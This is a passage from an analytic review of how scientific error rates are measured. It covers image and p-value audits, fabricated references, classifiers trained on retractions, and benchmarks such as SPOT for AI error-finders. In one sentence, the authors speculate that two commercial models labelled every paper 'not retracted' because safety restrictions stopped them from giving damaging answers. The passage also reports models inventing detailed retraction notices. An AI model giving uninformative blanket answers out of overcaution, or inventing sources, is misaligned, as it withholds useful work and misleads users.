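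When Bianchi and colleagues gave the checker only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the number of mistakes it found still rose since 2021, so longer papers can't fully explain the increase.

### Images and p-values

In the audit that found duplicated images in 3.8% of biomedical papers, Bik screened every paper and counted a case only if her two colleagues both agreed. This rule reduces false positives but can't recover duplications that Bik missed. The team didn't plant known duplications to measure how many she caught, so the 3.8% is best read as a minimum. If Bik caught 60% of the papers with visible duplications, the true rate was about 6.3%.

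A definition of error based on retractions would miss most of these papers. In a later audit of one journal, *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, Bik and colleagues found 59 papers with duplicated images. The journal retracted five of them and corrected most of the others.

Statistical reporting is easier to check by machine. In *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers reported with them. For example, if a paper reports a t-statistic of 1.5 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.04, statcheck calculates a p-value of about 0.14. The result that the paper presents as significant is then not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

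Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values published in eight major psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. About one p-value in ten didn't match its reported test statistic and degrees of freedom. Because a typical paper reports many p-values, about half of the papers had at least one mismatch, and about one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. Statcheck reads only results in psychology's standard format, so it misses mistakes elsewhere in a paper, and it can flag a legitimately adjusted p-value as an error.

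### Mathematics

The full results of MathArena's search for counterexamples, as given in Proofs and Prompts, include fewer problems of every severity in the recent papers:

| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Intent is clear but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
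| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

A drop in major errors this large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because a count of two papers out of 137 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5%.

If authors now repair errors before posting, which is one of Gehrunger's two explanations, π has fallen and the newer papers are more reliable. But if the other explanation is right and the model is worse at checking AI-written arguments, recall has fallen and the newer papers may be no more reliable than the older ones.

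The second explanation has trouble accounting for the whole drop. Gehrunger says that over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in the later period. Even if the model had missed every major error in a quarter of the papers, the rate would have fallen only from about 6% to 4.5%. To explain the rest of the drop, many more authors would have to be using AI without acknowledging it. The most serious errors also fell the most, which is consistent with authors repairing the worst problems first. This evidence is weaker, because a paper whose major error the model missed could also end up in a milder category. A direct test would be to plant the same kinds of false theorem in papers from both periods and see whether the model's recall fell.

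Human checkers also find errors in a large share of mathematics papers. Bernstein's *Proof errors* quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who read 51 reviews of published papers by the mathematician George Bergman. Lamport judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers, counting any incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author believed correct. MathArena's major and minor errors together come to 36% for the older papers. The two rates probably agree by coincidence, since a careful reader like Bergman can detect a faulty proof of a true theorem and a search for counterexamples can't.

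*From Euler to Today*, Igor Rivin's scan of mathematics on arXiv, covers far more papers than MathArena but has much weaker validation. It reports errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems and 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis. Rivin does not report the system's recall or its precision on a random sample of flags. Suppose the system flags 60% of flawed papers. The true error rate in dynamical systems is then 16% if it also flags 2% of sound papers, but under 3% if it flags 10% of them.

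The results for Euler suggest that false alarms could be common. Rivin's system compares each paper's argument with one that an AI model produces, then gives a verdict on both. Of the seven works by Euler that supposedly contain errors, the system marked Euler wrong and the model right in only two. It marked Euler's argument incomplete in one and both arguments wrong in the other four. At least some of the works are also English translations, so a translator could have introduced a mistake.

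The numbers also changed between versions. The abstract on the arXiv page for *From Euler to Today* gives geometric topology an error rate of 6.5% in 13,209 papers, while the full text gives 3.6% in 446. For category theory, the abstract reports no errors in 93 papers, while the full text reports 6.1% in 3,720 but still refers in places to a rate of 0%. Until mathematicians check a random sample of the flags, Rivin's percentages measure how often the system flagged papers in each field and are weak evidence of how often the papers were wrong.

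### How often does a fake reference lead to a retraction?

Fake references are useful for measuring the detection probability d, because a program can search for them without understanding the paper. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their program looked up the PubMed number attached to each reference and compared the record with the details given in the paper. If they differed in more than formatting, the program searched four databases for the reference's title. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the databases contained that title.

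The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 880 papers checked. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those 2,810 papers. They had taken some action, including corrections, on only about 45, so at most 1.6% had been retracted. Allowing for the program's 91% precision raises this limit only to about 1.8%.

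Counting only publishers' notices would give an estimate of one paper in 55,000 with a fake reference. The absence of a notice is almost worthless as evidence that a paper has no fake references, since it lowers the chance that it has one only from about one in 880 to one in 894.

The detection probability will likely rise with time. Fake references appeared in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025, so most of the affected papers were probably little more than a year old when the researchers looked for publisher action in February 2026. Many retractions take longer than that.

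Publishers may also decide that a fake reference doesn't justify a retraction. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a disagreement about this. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, think publishers should retract any paper with a fake reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the fake references, and points out that 91% of the affected papers had just one or two. By Topaz's standard, few of the papers should be retracted and most should be corrected, but hardly any have been corrected.

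Public exposure doesn't guarantee a correction either. In November 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to Ivan Oransky. A year later the journal still hadn't updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026). By contrast, Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis took about six months to retract an editorial by the editors of one of its journals, who couldn't explain the fake references in it.

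The audit almost certainly missed most fake references. At the end of 2025 it was finding 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references it could check. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for the same archive in 2025, about 20 times as high. The main reason for the gap is probably that Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. A nonexistent article has no PubMed number, so their program could catch a fake only if a person or a publisher's software had attached a real article's number to it. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of titles they couldn't find in any database, then subtracted the share they couldn't find before AI writing tools became common. Their estimate could be too high if authors now cite more obscure but genuine works.

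### Why these rates can't be averaged

| Error | Papers | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| A fabricated reference with a PubMed number | Open-access biomedicine | 0.11% |
| A duplicated image | Biomedicine | 3.8% |
| A major counterexample | Mathematics, up to July 2026 | 5.9% |
| An error according to Rivin's system | Dynamical systems | 11.4% |
| A wrong p-value that changes significance | Psychology | 13% |
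| Any wrong p-value | Psychology | 50% |
| Any objective mistake that the checker reported | AI | 99.2% |

The average of these seven numbers is 26%, but it isn't the error rate of any literature. Adding one more audit of fabricated references would lower it to about 23%, even though the papers would be the same. The shares can't be added together either, because the same paper may have a duplicated image, a wrong p-value and a fake reference.

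Some of the rates were also checked more thoroughly than others. Human judges confirmed every duplicated image, but nobody confirmed most of the mistakes in the AI papers. Even two rates for the same fault can differ widely, as the fake references show. Comparing fields would require the same checker, the same definition of an error and a separate measurement of recall in each field, since a model might find mistakes in algebra much more easily than in geometry.

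The right value of π therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A mathematician who plans to build on a theorem from early 2026 can start from MathArena's 6% and raise it to allow for errors the model missed. The 99.2% for AI papers is no use to the mathematician and not much use to a reader of AI papers, because it includes every wrong cross-reference. None of the seven rates is a good starting point for a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works. The doctor needs to know how often trials of that kind reach a false conclusion, and finding that out usually takes new trials.

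## Classifiers trained on retraction records

An editor can't use a field's overall error rate to decide which papers are riskiest and should be rechecked. Several teams have tried to rank papers by training classifiers on the ones journals have retracted. In 2016, David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock compared the wording of nearly 250 papers retracted for data fraud with that of about as many unretracted papers, and found that the fraudulent papers had more jargon and were harder to read. Newer classifiers use more papers and better language models, but their examples of good research are still mostly papers that nobody has flagged.

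### Building the training set

Fletcher and Stevenson, whose dataset has 9,028 papers, half of them retracted, went through the usual steps:

1. **Choose retracted papers.** They took articles and reviews published from 2000 to 2020 in journals with at least five retractions. They left out conference papers because of the IEEE's mass retractions.
2. **Match them with controls.** For each retracted paper they drew a random unretracted one from the same journal and year. It qualified if neither Retraction Watch nor the research catalogue OpenAlex listed it as retracted and it contained no telltale word such as "withdrawn".
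3. **Pick features.** They used the title, abstract, topic, publication year, citation count, first author and first author's country.
4. **Train.** The models learned to tell the two groups apart on 64% of the papers, with another 16% for tuning.
5. **Test.** The remaining 20% showed how often the models were right.

Nobody read the control papers to check for errors. During training, a model is penalized for classifying a control as retracted, so if a control has an undiscovered error, the model learns to classify similar papers as sound. In testing, flagging a control with an undiscovered error counts as a false alarm. Fletcher and Stevenson call the controls only "non-retracted", which is fair if the aim is to predict retractions. But even that label can be wrong, because OpenAlex had failed to mark 7.5% of the retracted papers in the dataset.

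If the controls came from the whole literature, a classifier could do well just by learning to recognise Hindawi's journals. Matching them to the retracted papers by journal and year prevents this, but it also makes bad controls more likely. If a special issue contained 40 fake papers and the publisher caught 30, the other ten could be chosen as "good" examples.

The retracted papers in a training set need checking too. *THEMIS* (2026), a test of how well AI systems spot fraud in papers, started with 1,432 retracted papers from Retraction Watch and PubPeer. It excluded cases such as publisher mistakes and minor formatting errors, and at least two people verified each paper it kept. Only 41 matched its definitions of fraud. The other 1,391 weren't necessarily sound, but a classifier trained on all 1,432 would have learned very little about those kinds of fraud.

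### How well they separate the two groups

Fletcher and Stevenson's most accurate model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, was right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its precision on retracted papers was 0.68 and its recall was 0.69. One version of Google's Gemma 2 caught 96% of the retracted papers but also marked 90% of the controls as retracted.

Two commercial models that had not been trained on the dataset, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classed every paper as not retracted. Fletcher and Stevenson suspect that safety restrictions prevented the models from giving damaging answers. Always answering "not retracted" is right half the time on this test, but on the real literature it would be right more than 99% of the time without identifying any retracted papers.

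Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, repeated the 2016 comparison with more papers and classified the reasons for retraction more carefully. Two language models sorted 16,663 retraction notices into fraud, not fraud and unclear, and a third settled the 297 cases where their labels differed. This produced 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. Markowitz could get full texts for 800 of them and their controls, which came from the same journal and year and nearly always covered the same topic. Markowitz calls the controls "genuine", although the only evidence for this is that they don't appear in a list of 43,261 retracted papers.

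Five measures of obscure writing identified the fraudulent papers with 60.7% accuracy, and a model using all common words and two-word phrases reached 75.6%. The frauds had more jargon and fewer adjectives than the controls, but they were easier to read, the reverse of the 2016 result. Markowitz suggests that paper mills may write simple, formulaic prose. A classifier that relied on the 2016 readability result would now tend to rate the frauds as less suspicious than the controls. Markowitz considers the accuracies too low for detecting future fraud.

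The system in *Pub-Guard-LLM* also explains its verdicts. The developers had a larger model write a justification for each paper's label, then trained a smaller model on the labels and justifications. Because the justifications supported whatever label the retraction record gave, the smaller model learned to defend unflagged papers even when they had hidden errors. The system's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.2 out of 100 across five test sets. Marking every paper as retracted would have averaged about 47.

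*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest screen. Jennifer Byrne is the cancer researcher who warned that all of the literature looks clean without flags. The team trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 papers that Retraction Watch attributes to paper mills, plus the same number of controls. The model flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers, or 9.9%.

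Scancar and colleagues recognized that randomly chosen controls would include undetected fakes, so they chose papers that seemed unlikely to be fake. About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded paper-mill retractions. Another third came from four elite journals, and most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. They also removed any control with a concern on PubPeer. They call the controls "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers", a more careful description than "genuine" or "legitimate". The model caught 87% of paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of controls in one test and 1% in another.

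### Signs of error or signs of investigation?

A retraction requires both a problem and somebody who acts on it, so a classifier can succeed by learning who gets investigated. To see which features mattered, Fletcher and Stevenson removed them one at a time and retrained their simpler models:

| Feature removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Publication year | 64.1% |
| Topic | 64.4% |
| Citation count | 64.8% |
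| Title | 64.8% |
| First author | 64.9% |
| First author's country | 64.9% |
| Abstract | 65.5% |

The eight simpler models average 64.5% with every feature included. Removing the year lowers that average by less than half a percentage point, and removing the abstract seems to raise it slightly. The test set had only about 1,800 papers, so differences this small could easily be chance. Still, the abstract is the only feature that describes the research in any detail, and a classifier that does as well without it probably isn't finding flaws in the research. Fletcher and Stevenson draw much the same conclusion.

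The researchers also think the models learned how retractions rose over time. That is hard to reconcile with the matching, because each retracted paper has a control from the same year, so the year alone can't distinguish them. The year might help in combination with citation counts, since 20 citations mean something different for a paper from 2005 than for one from 2019.

Citation counts are a more serious problem because Fletcher and Stevenson collected them in July 2024, after the retractions. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with unretracted ones from the same journals and years. The retracted papers drew about 1.3 times as many citations in each of the five years before the retraction, but only about half as many two years after it. A low count can therefore be a result of the retraction,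 and an editor judging a new manuscript won't have that information. The higher counts before retraction are consistent with journals catching errors in papers that people use, although paper mills citing their own papers could also produce them.

Reputation made a much bigger difference in *Pub-Guard-LLM*. The developers added citation-based ratings for authors, institutions and journals, and removing them lowered the score from 76.2 to 66.5. They didn't match controls by journal, so the system could learn to suspect papers in low-ranked journals. A bias-detection program compared papers on similar subjects and found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46.1% of 2,192 cases. One of three doctors who reviewed the system's explanations objected to discrediting an author over a low h-index, because "Everyone has to start somewhere".

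The developers then trained the system on extra copies of papers with one reputation rating reversed. Cases of bias against low-ranked journals fell from 1,011 to 542, and the score fell to 69.0. The developers describe this as a trade-off between performance and bias, but the score measures agreement with retraction records. If journals investigate unknown authors more readily than famous ones, a system that reproduces this pattern will score better without being better at finding errors.

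### Did the cancer screen learn a country?

The model in the cancer screen flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Paper mills sell heavily to authors in China, so a large gap is plausible. But Chinese papers made up most of the paper-mill examples and only 5% of the controls in the training data, so the model could have learned features of Chinese scientific writing rather than those of paper-mill work.

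Scancar and colleagues offer a partial defence to the concern that the model is biased against Chinese authors. Of the paper-mill papers the model missed, 90% were Chinese, compared with 47% of all papers in the tests. They reason that a biased model wouldn't miss so many Chinese papers.

This comparison doesn't support them, because half of the papers in the tests were controls, and few of those can have been Chinese. For the overall share to be 47%, around 90% of the paper-mill papers must have been Chinese. If the model missed paper-mill papers from every country at the same rate, around 90% of the misses would also be Chinese. The low number of false alarms doesn't settle it either, because the tests contained few honest Chinese papers that the model could have wrongly flagged.

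The false-alarm rate for honest Chinese papers matters enormously. With a recall of 87%, the correction for a checker's mistakes gives these estimates:

| False-alarm rate for honest Chinese papers | Chinese cancer papers from paper mills |
|---|---|
| 4% | 38% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 35% | 1% |

Other evidence suggests that the model learned more than nationality. Earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines in 873 cancer papers. Without having those findings, the model flagged 72% of the papers, twice its rate for Chinese papers in general. Part of the difference may come from topic, because the model flags laboratory research much more often than population studies, for example. Comparing the 873 papers with others on the same genes from the same countries would show how much of the difference comes from topic.

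### One retraction per 430 flags

Even a classifier that had learned nothing but signs of error would struggle outside a balanced test. The classifier below has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, close to Fletcher and Stevenson's results, and one published paper in 1,000 is retracted:

| | Balanced test | Published literature |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Unretracted papers | 1,000 | 99,900 |
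| Flags on retracted papers | 700 | 70 |
| Flags on unretracted papers | 300 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 70% | 0.23% |

An editor would have to check about 430 flagged papers to find one retracted paper. Picking papers at random would take 1,000, so the classifier helps, but it is far from usable as a screen. The false-alarm rate would have to drop from 30% to 0.07% for half of the flagged papers to be retracted at the same recall. *Pub-Guard-LLM* kept retracted papers in the minority to make its benchmark realistic, but they still make up roughly a quarter of it, about 250 times the share in this example.

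Some publishers and volunteers already treat a paper as suspect if it cites retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi tested this signal on 10.5 million biomedical papers by counting their references to papers retracted by January 2024, then tracking which of the 10.5 million journals retracted by October 2026. Journals retracted only 0.041% of them. Of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, only 0.9% were retracted, though that was 22 times the average. Excluding reviews, which cite many papers of all kinds, raised the rate to 2.2%. Of the papers that journals did retract, 84% cited no retracted work.

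The same study shows how much retraction depends on what publishers are doing at the time. Ranking papers by their journal's past retraction rate worked well from a starting date of September 2023, during a wave of mass retractions. Journals went on to retract 6.8% of the top 1,000 papers. When the starting date was four months later, they retracted one of the top 1,000. The papers in those journals can't have improved that much in four months, so the earlier ranking worked mainly because publishers were retracting papers in bulk.

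Citing retracted work was a more reliable predictor. Even among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had three times the odds of later being retracted. But such citations may also attract scrutiny. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, the creator of a tool that finds these papers has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them, asking readers to reassess them. Those comments could have led to some of the later retractions.

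The base rate is much higher for paper mills, so a flag is more likely to be right. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 70% of their flags are right if 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills. But with a 10% share and a 4% false-alarm rate, their model would have flagged nearly 13% of papers, rather than the 9.9% it did flag. At the same false-alarm rate, 9.9% implies that about 7% of papers come from mills and 59% of flags are right. With the 1% false-alarm rate from their other test, the share is about 10% and 92% of flags are right. All of these figures assume that ordinary cancer papers are falsely flagged as rarely as the elite and Nordic controls were.

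### False alarms that might be right

The table's 29,970 flags on unretracted papers are false alarms only if the aim is to predict retractions. Suppose 5% of the unretracted papers, or 4,995, have errors as serious as those in the retracted ones. If these errors look the same to the classifier, it flags 70% of these papers, or about 3,500. Nearly 12% of all the papers it flags are then seriously flawed, which is about 50 times the measured precision. An editor might well be willing to check eight or nine papers to find one with serious errors.

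But papers with hidden errors may not look like the retracted ones. If the classifier mainly learned which papers get investigated, it might flag papers with hidden errors only 30% of the time, the same rate as other unretracted papers. About 1,500 of the 4,995 papers with hidden errors would then be flagged, and 5.2% of all flagged papers would be flawed. Since 5.1% of all the papers are flawed, the editor would learn practically nothing about undiscovered errors from a flag, even though the classifier scored 70% on its test.

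Retraction records can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Mohasel Arjomandi rightly calls the measured precision a lower bound on the share of flagged papers that are problematic, but we can't tell from it how much higher the real share is. Specialists could find out by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged papers without knowing which are which. None of the teams behind these classifiers appears to have arranged this. The doctors who reviewed *Pub-Guard-LLM*'s verdicts saw only abstracts and reputation data, which can't reveal an invented dataset.

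### Do language models know what is retracted?

A language model might recognise a retracted paper simply because its training data mentioned the retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether journals had retracted them. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and all the retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look up the retractions.

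| Model | Retracted papers it recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted, where chance would predict an overlap of about one at most, so their answers weren't guesses. They wrongly labelled an unretracted paper as retracted in about 0.1% of usable answers, sometimes with a detailed but made-up retraction notice. Even correct answers often came with a wrong reason. For instance, Gemma 3 correctly identified a famous superconductivity paper as retracted but gave an explanation that conflicts with the journal's notice.

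An answer of "retracted" from one of these models is therefore strong evidence that a well-known paper has been retracted, but "not retracted" is almost no evidence that it hasn't. From GPT OSS, that answer lowers the odds of a retraction by only about 18%. The effect would presumably be even smaller for obscure papers.

The models' explanations for a "no" often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title and abstract. They treated the absence of a notice in that text as evidence that none existed. This might also explain why the commercial models in Fletcher and Stevenson's test identified no papers as retracted, since that dataset excluded papers containing words such as "retracted".

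Thelwall also asked the three models whether published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. They flagged most papers in all eight journals tested, and Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% in each. A manual check of 30 papers found only two plausible problems. The models would therefore classify a typical paper as both not retracted and clearly wrong, and neither answer gives a reader much information about the paper.

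### Retracted papers in training data

Part of the reason may be that training data often don't mention that a paper was retracted. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a model would be trained on them as on any other paper.

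The count is fairly reliable. Gracia's first check of the matching method fell short of the standard set in advance, but in a larger check, 145 of 150 matches were right. The 79% is less certain, because an AI model did the reading and no person reviewed those cases. The notices mention errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matches and fabricated or falsified data for 7%, and many of the rest concern plagiarism or duplicate publication, so not all of these papers are false.

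Gracia recommends attaching the retraction notice to each paper as a label that dataset builders can use. A related experiment on EU laws suggests that labels help. Five models saw the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and had to say which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version carried its date and the correction was marked as such, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Those labels were in the question, though, and Gracia didn't test labels in training data.

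Labelling or removing 12,200 papers takes little effort and seems clearly worth doing, but it deals only with errors that journals have already acted on. If journals retract one wrong paper in 100, then 99 wrong papers stay unlabelled for each one that gets a label, and a model might even learn to rate those 99 as more reliable because they have no label.

### Remedies nobody used

Markowitz, Fletcher and Stevenson, Scancar and colleagues, and the *Pub-Guard-LLM* developers did not use positive-unlabeled training methods. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes several such methods, some of which suit retraction records better than others.

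Elkan and Noto's method needs a constant detection probability d. That assumption is clearly false across the whole literature, but it is more defensible among papers from one journal and year, which have similar readers and editors. Matched controls therefore already make part of the correction, as long as people use the scores only to compare papers from the same journal and year. The method would still need the true flag rate from another source.

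Another option is to take the unflagged papers that a classifier rates as most likely to be wrong, relabel them as errors, and train again. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* uses this approach for other tasks, but it would be dangerous here. If the first model had learned to associate Chinese gene studies with fraud, relabelling would mark thousands of them as fraudulent and strengthen the association in the next model.

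Weighting each retraction by 1/d, where d is the probability that a flawed paper is retracted, would counteract uneven scrutiny, but it requires measuring d for each kind of paper. The audit of fabricated references could supply a separate d for each journal or country, although the resulting weights would be a guess for any fault other than fake references.

Of these teams, Scancar and colleagues came closest to a remedy by choosing controls that were unlikely to be undetected fakes, a common way to handle unlabeled data. This reduces the number of fakes among the controls, but it also makes the controls differ from the fakes in country and prestige as well as honesty. Controls that have passed a check would avoid much of this problem. For example, researchers could use Bik and colleagues' image audit to train a classifier on faulty papers and papers that passed inspection from the same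 journal, year and country, although it would learn only about duplicated images.

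## Scoring AI error-finders against an incomplete answer key

Some classifiers only rank papers by risk, but newer AI tools read a whole paper and list specific errors, such as a wrong sign in an equation or a duplicated image. To score these tools, researchers usually run them on papers with known errors and compare their flags with a list of those errors, called the answer key. The listed errors come from correction records or were planted by the researchers, so the key leaves out any errors that nobody has noticed.

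Suppose two tools each raise 200 flags on the same papers. The papers contain 400 real errors, but only 20 of them are in the key.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 200 | 200 |
| Flags that are real errors | 120 | 12 |
| Flags that match the key | 12 | 12 |
| Measured precision | 6% | 6% |
| True precision | 60% | 6% |
| Measured recall | 60% | 60% |
| True recall | 30% | 3% |

Someone with only the key would think the tools were equally good, although A's flags are right ten times as often. A tool that flagged all 400 errors and nothing else would have a measured precision of 5%, slightly worse than B's.

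Measured recall is misleading for a different reason. The errors in the key may be easier or harder to find than the rest. If a tool finds 18 of the 20 listed errors but only 19 of the 380 unlisted ones, its measured recall is 90% and its true recall is 9%. Measured recall can also be too low. A tool that is good at spotting wrong units but bad at checking proofs would do poorly on a key that lists only failed proofs, even if wrong units were by far the most common error.

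### How SPOT got its answer key

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, introduced a benchmark called SPOT, with a key drawn from correction records. They built it in five steps:

1. They collected comments from PubPeer and from WithdrarXiv, a dataset of 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv along with the authors' reasons.
2. The model GPT-4o kept only comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table. This left 27,233 candidates, 93% of them from PubPeer.
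3. GPT-4o dropped errors that nobody could detect without other papers, data or code. The researchers also dropped papers from before 2024, which the models might have seen in training. Only 273 candidates remained.
4. They kept an error only if the paper's own authors had admitted it, either by withdrawing the paper or in a reply on PubPeer.
5. Two groups of annotators confirmed that the error was still visible in the archived paper.

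SPOT contains 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The largest groups are 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 inconsistencies in data. Duplicated figures were even more common at first, so the researchers removed some to stop them dominating. SPOT's mix of errors therefore does not match the mix in the literature, or even the mix on PubPeer.

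These steps make it very likely that the listed errors are real, but none involves looking for unreported errors. In SPOT, 76 of the 83 papers have exactly one listed error. The checker in *To Err Is Human* reported nearly five mistakes per AI paper, most of them minor. If SPOT's papers had five errors each, a perfect tool would have a measured precision of about 22%.

### Counting every unlisted flag as false

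In SPOT, a flag counts as correct only if its location matches a listed error and another model, GPT-4.1, confirms that both descriptions refer to the same problem. Every other flag counts as a false positive. Son and colleagues concede that a model could find a genuine error outside the list, but say their case studies suggest this is "highly unlikely". They advise readers who doubt that the list is complete to look at recall instead of precision.

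For the case studies, specialists examined flags that two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had raised on withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science, and consulted the papers' authors when unsure. In one mathematics paper, both models flagged only Section 3, the one part that the real mistake didn't affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 flagged a contradiction about the concentration of an acid, because it had confused the concentration before mixing with the one after. But Gemini correctly flagged that the same paper gave a surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times too small. This was the only genuine unlisted error the specialists found.

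The case studies are decent evidence that most of the two models' flags that weren't on SPOT's list were false. They are much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because models that misread papers this badly would also miss most of the errors the list omits. Gemini's measured precision was so low, at 3.1%, that even rare correct flags outside the list would matter. If one in 30 of its unlisted flags was right, its true precision was 6.3%, about double.

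The SPOT paper itself contains an unlisted error. It says the benchmark leaves out errors "with explicit acknowledgment" from the original authors, but the rest of the passage makes clear that "with" should be "without". A tool that flagged this would be right, but SPOT's rule would count the flag as false.

Of the ten models Son and colleagues tested, o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. It raised roughly 300 flags, about four per paper, and about 19 of them matched errors listed in the answer key. Based on the key alone, true precision could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, though the case studies suggest it was near the bottom of that range.

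Counting unlisted flags as false does more harm as tools improve, because better tools find more real errors that are missing from the answer key. Researchers have since confirmed 83% of a newer checker's flags on AI papers, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that an unlisted flag is probably wrong.

### Newer scores on SPOT

The 2025 scores are now mostly outdated. In June 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reported results on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7%. The tool splits a paper into overlapping segments and spends more computing time on the difficult ones. It then merges the reports and uses web searches to remove invented objections.

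Google's researchers list 21.1% as the previous best result, which exaggerates the improvement. That score covers all 91 errors in SPOT, including the duplicated figures, none of which o3 found even in four attempts. o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in four attempts. The new test's grader was also more lenient, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error, although a person checked every grade.

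The researchers say that if arXiv had run a single model call on each submission, it would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. Catching them would depend on somebody recognising the right flags among the wrong ones, and the researchers give no precision for either system on SPOT. In their own example, a model raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error each time, so a person has to read about 100 flags to find one that matters.

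### Withdrawn papers with a stated error

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used WithdrarXiv on a larger scale, starting with 6,018 papers withdrawn because of critical errors. Many of the withdrawal comments mention only "some mistakes", so the researchers used a model and then a manual review to find those that described a specific, detectable error. They also removed comments with identical wording about a sign error in equation 1, which looked like a template. This left 1,225 papers, which they named WithdrarXiv-Check, and they tested five models on 245 of them.

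Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Two AI judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then decided whether any of them matched the error in the author's comment. By this measure o3 did best, finding the stated error in 48% of papers. But the judges often disagreed. Gemini alone would have given o3 80%, while o3 alone would have given itself 50%. In one case, Gemini accepted a reported problem with an unnumbered equation as a match for an error in equation 13, on the grounds that it was "extremely likely" to be the same equation.

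The judges in this study read each paper and decided whether each reported problem was real, whereas SPOT treated unlisted problems as false. The first row below is calculated from the number of papers in which o3 found the stated error and the number of problems it reported.

| What decides whether a flag is right | Precision of o3's flags |
|---|---|
| The author's withdrawal comment | About 10% |
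| Both AI judges together | 29.5% |
| o3 as the only judge | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge | 55.0% |

Estimates of the same flags' precision therefore range from 10% to 55%, and no specialist checked which is closest to the truth. Zhang and Abernethy call their precision figures rough estimates and note that they had no gold standard. The 10% figure is probably too low, because many of these papers had not been peer reviewed and may contain several serious errors besides the one that made the author withdraw the paper.

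### Errors planted by a model

Researchers who plant errors in papers know exactly where the errors are and don't have to rely on authors to admit them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 to insert errors into machine-learning papers from the 2025 ICML conference. Each error had to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits. This produced 713 altered papers. A model under test then ranked the passages it identified as most likely to contain an error.

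GPT 5 did best, with the planted error among its top three passages 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. GPT 5 had also written 265 of the errors, and a model might be unusually good or bad at spotting its own style of mistake.

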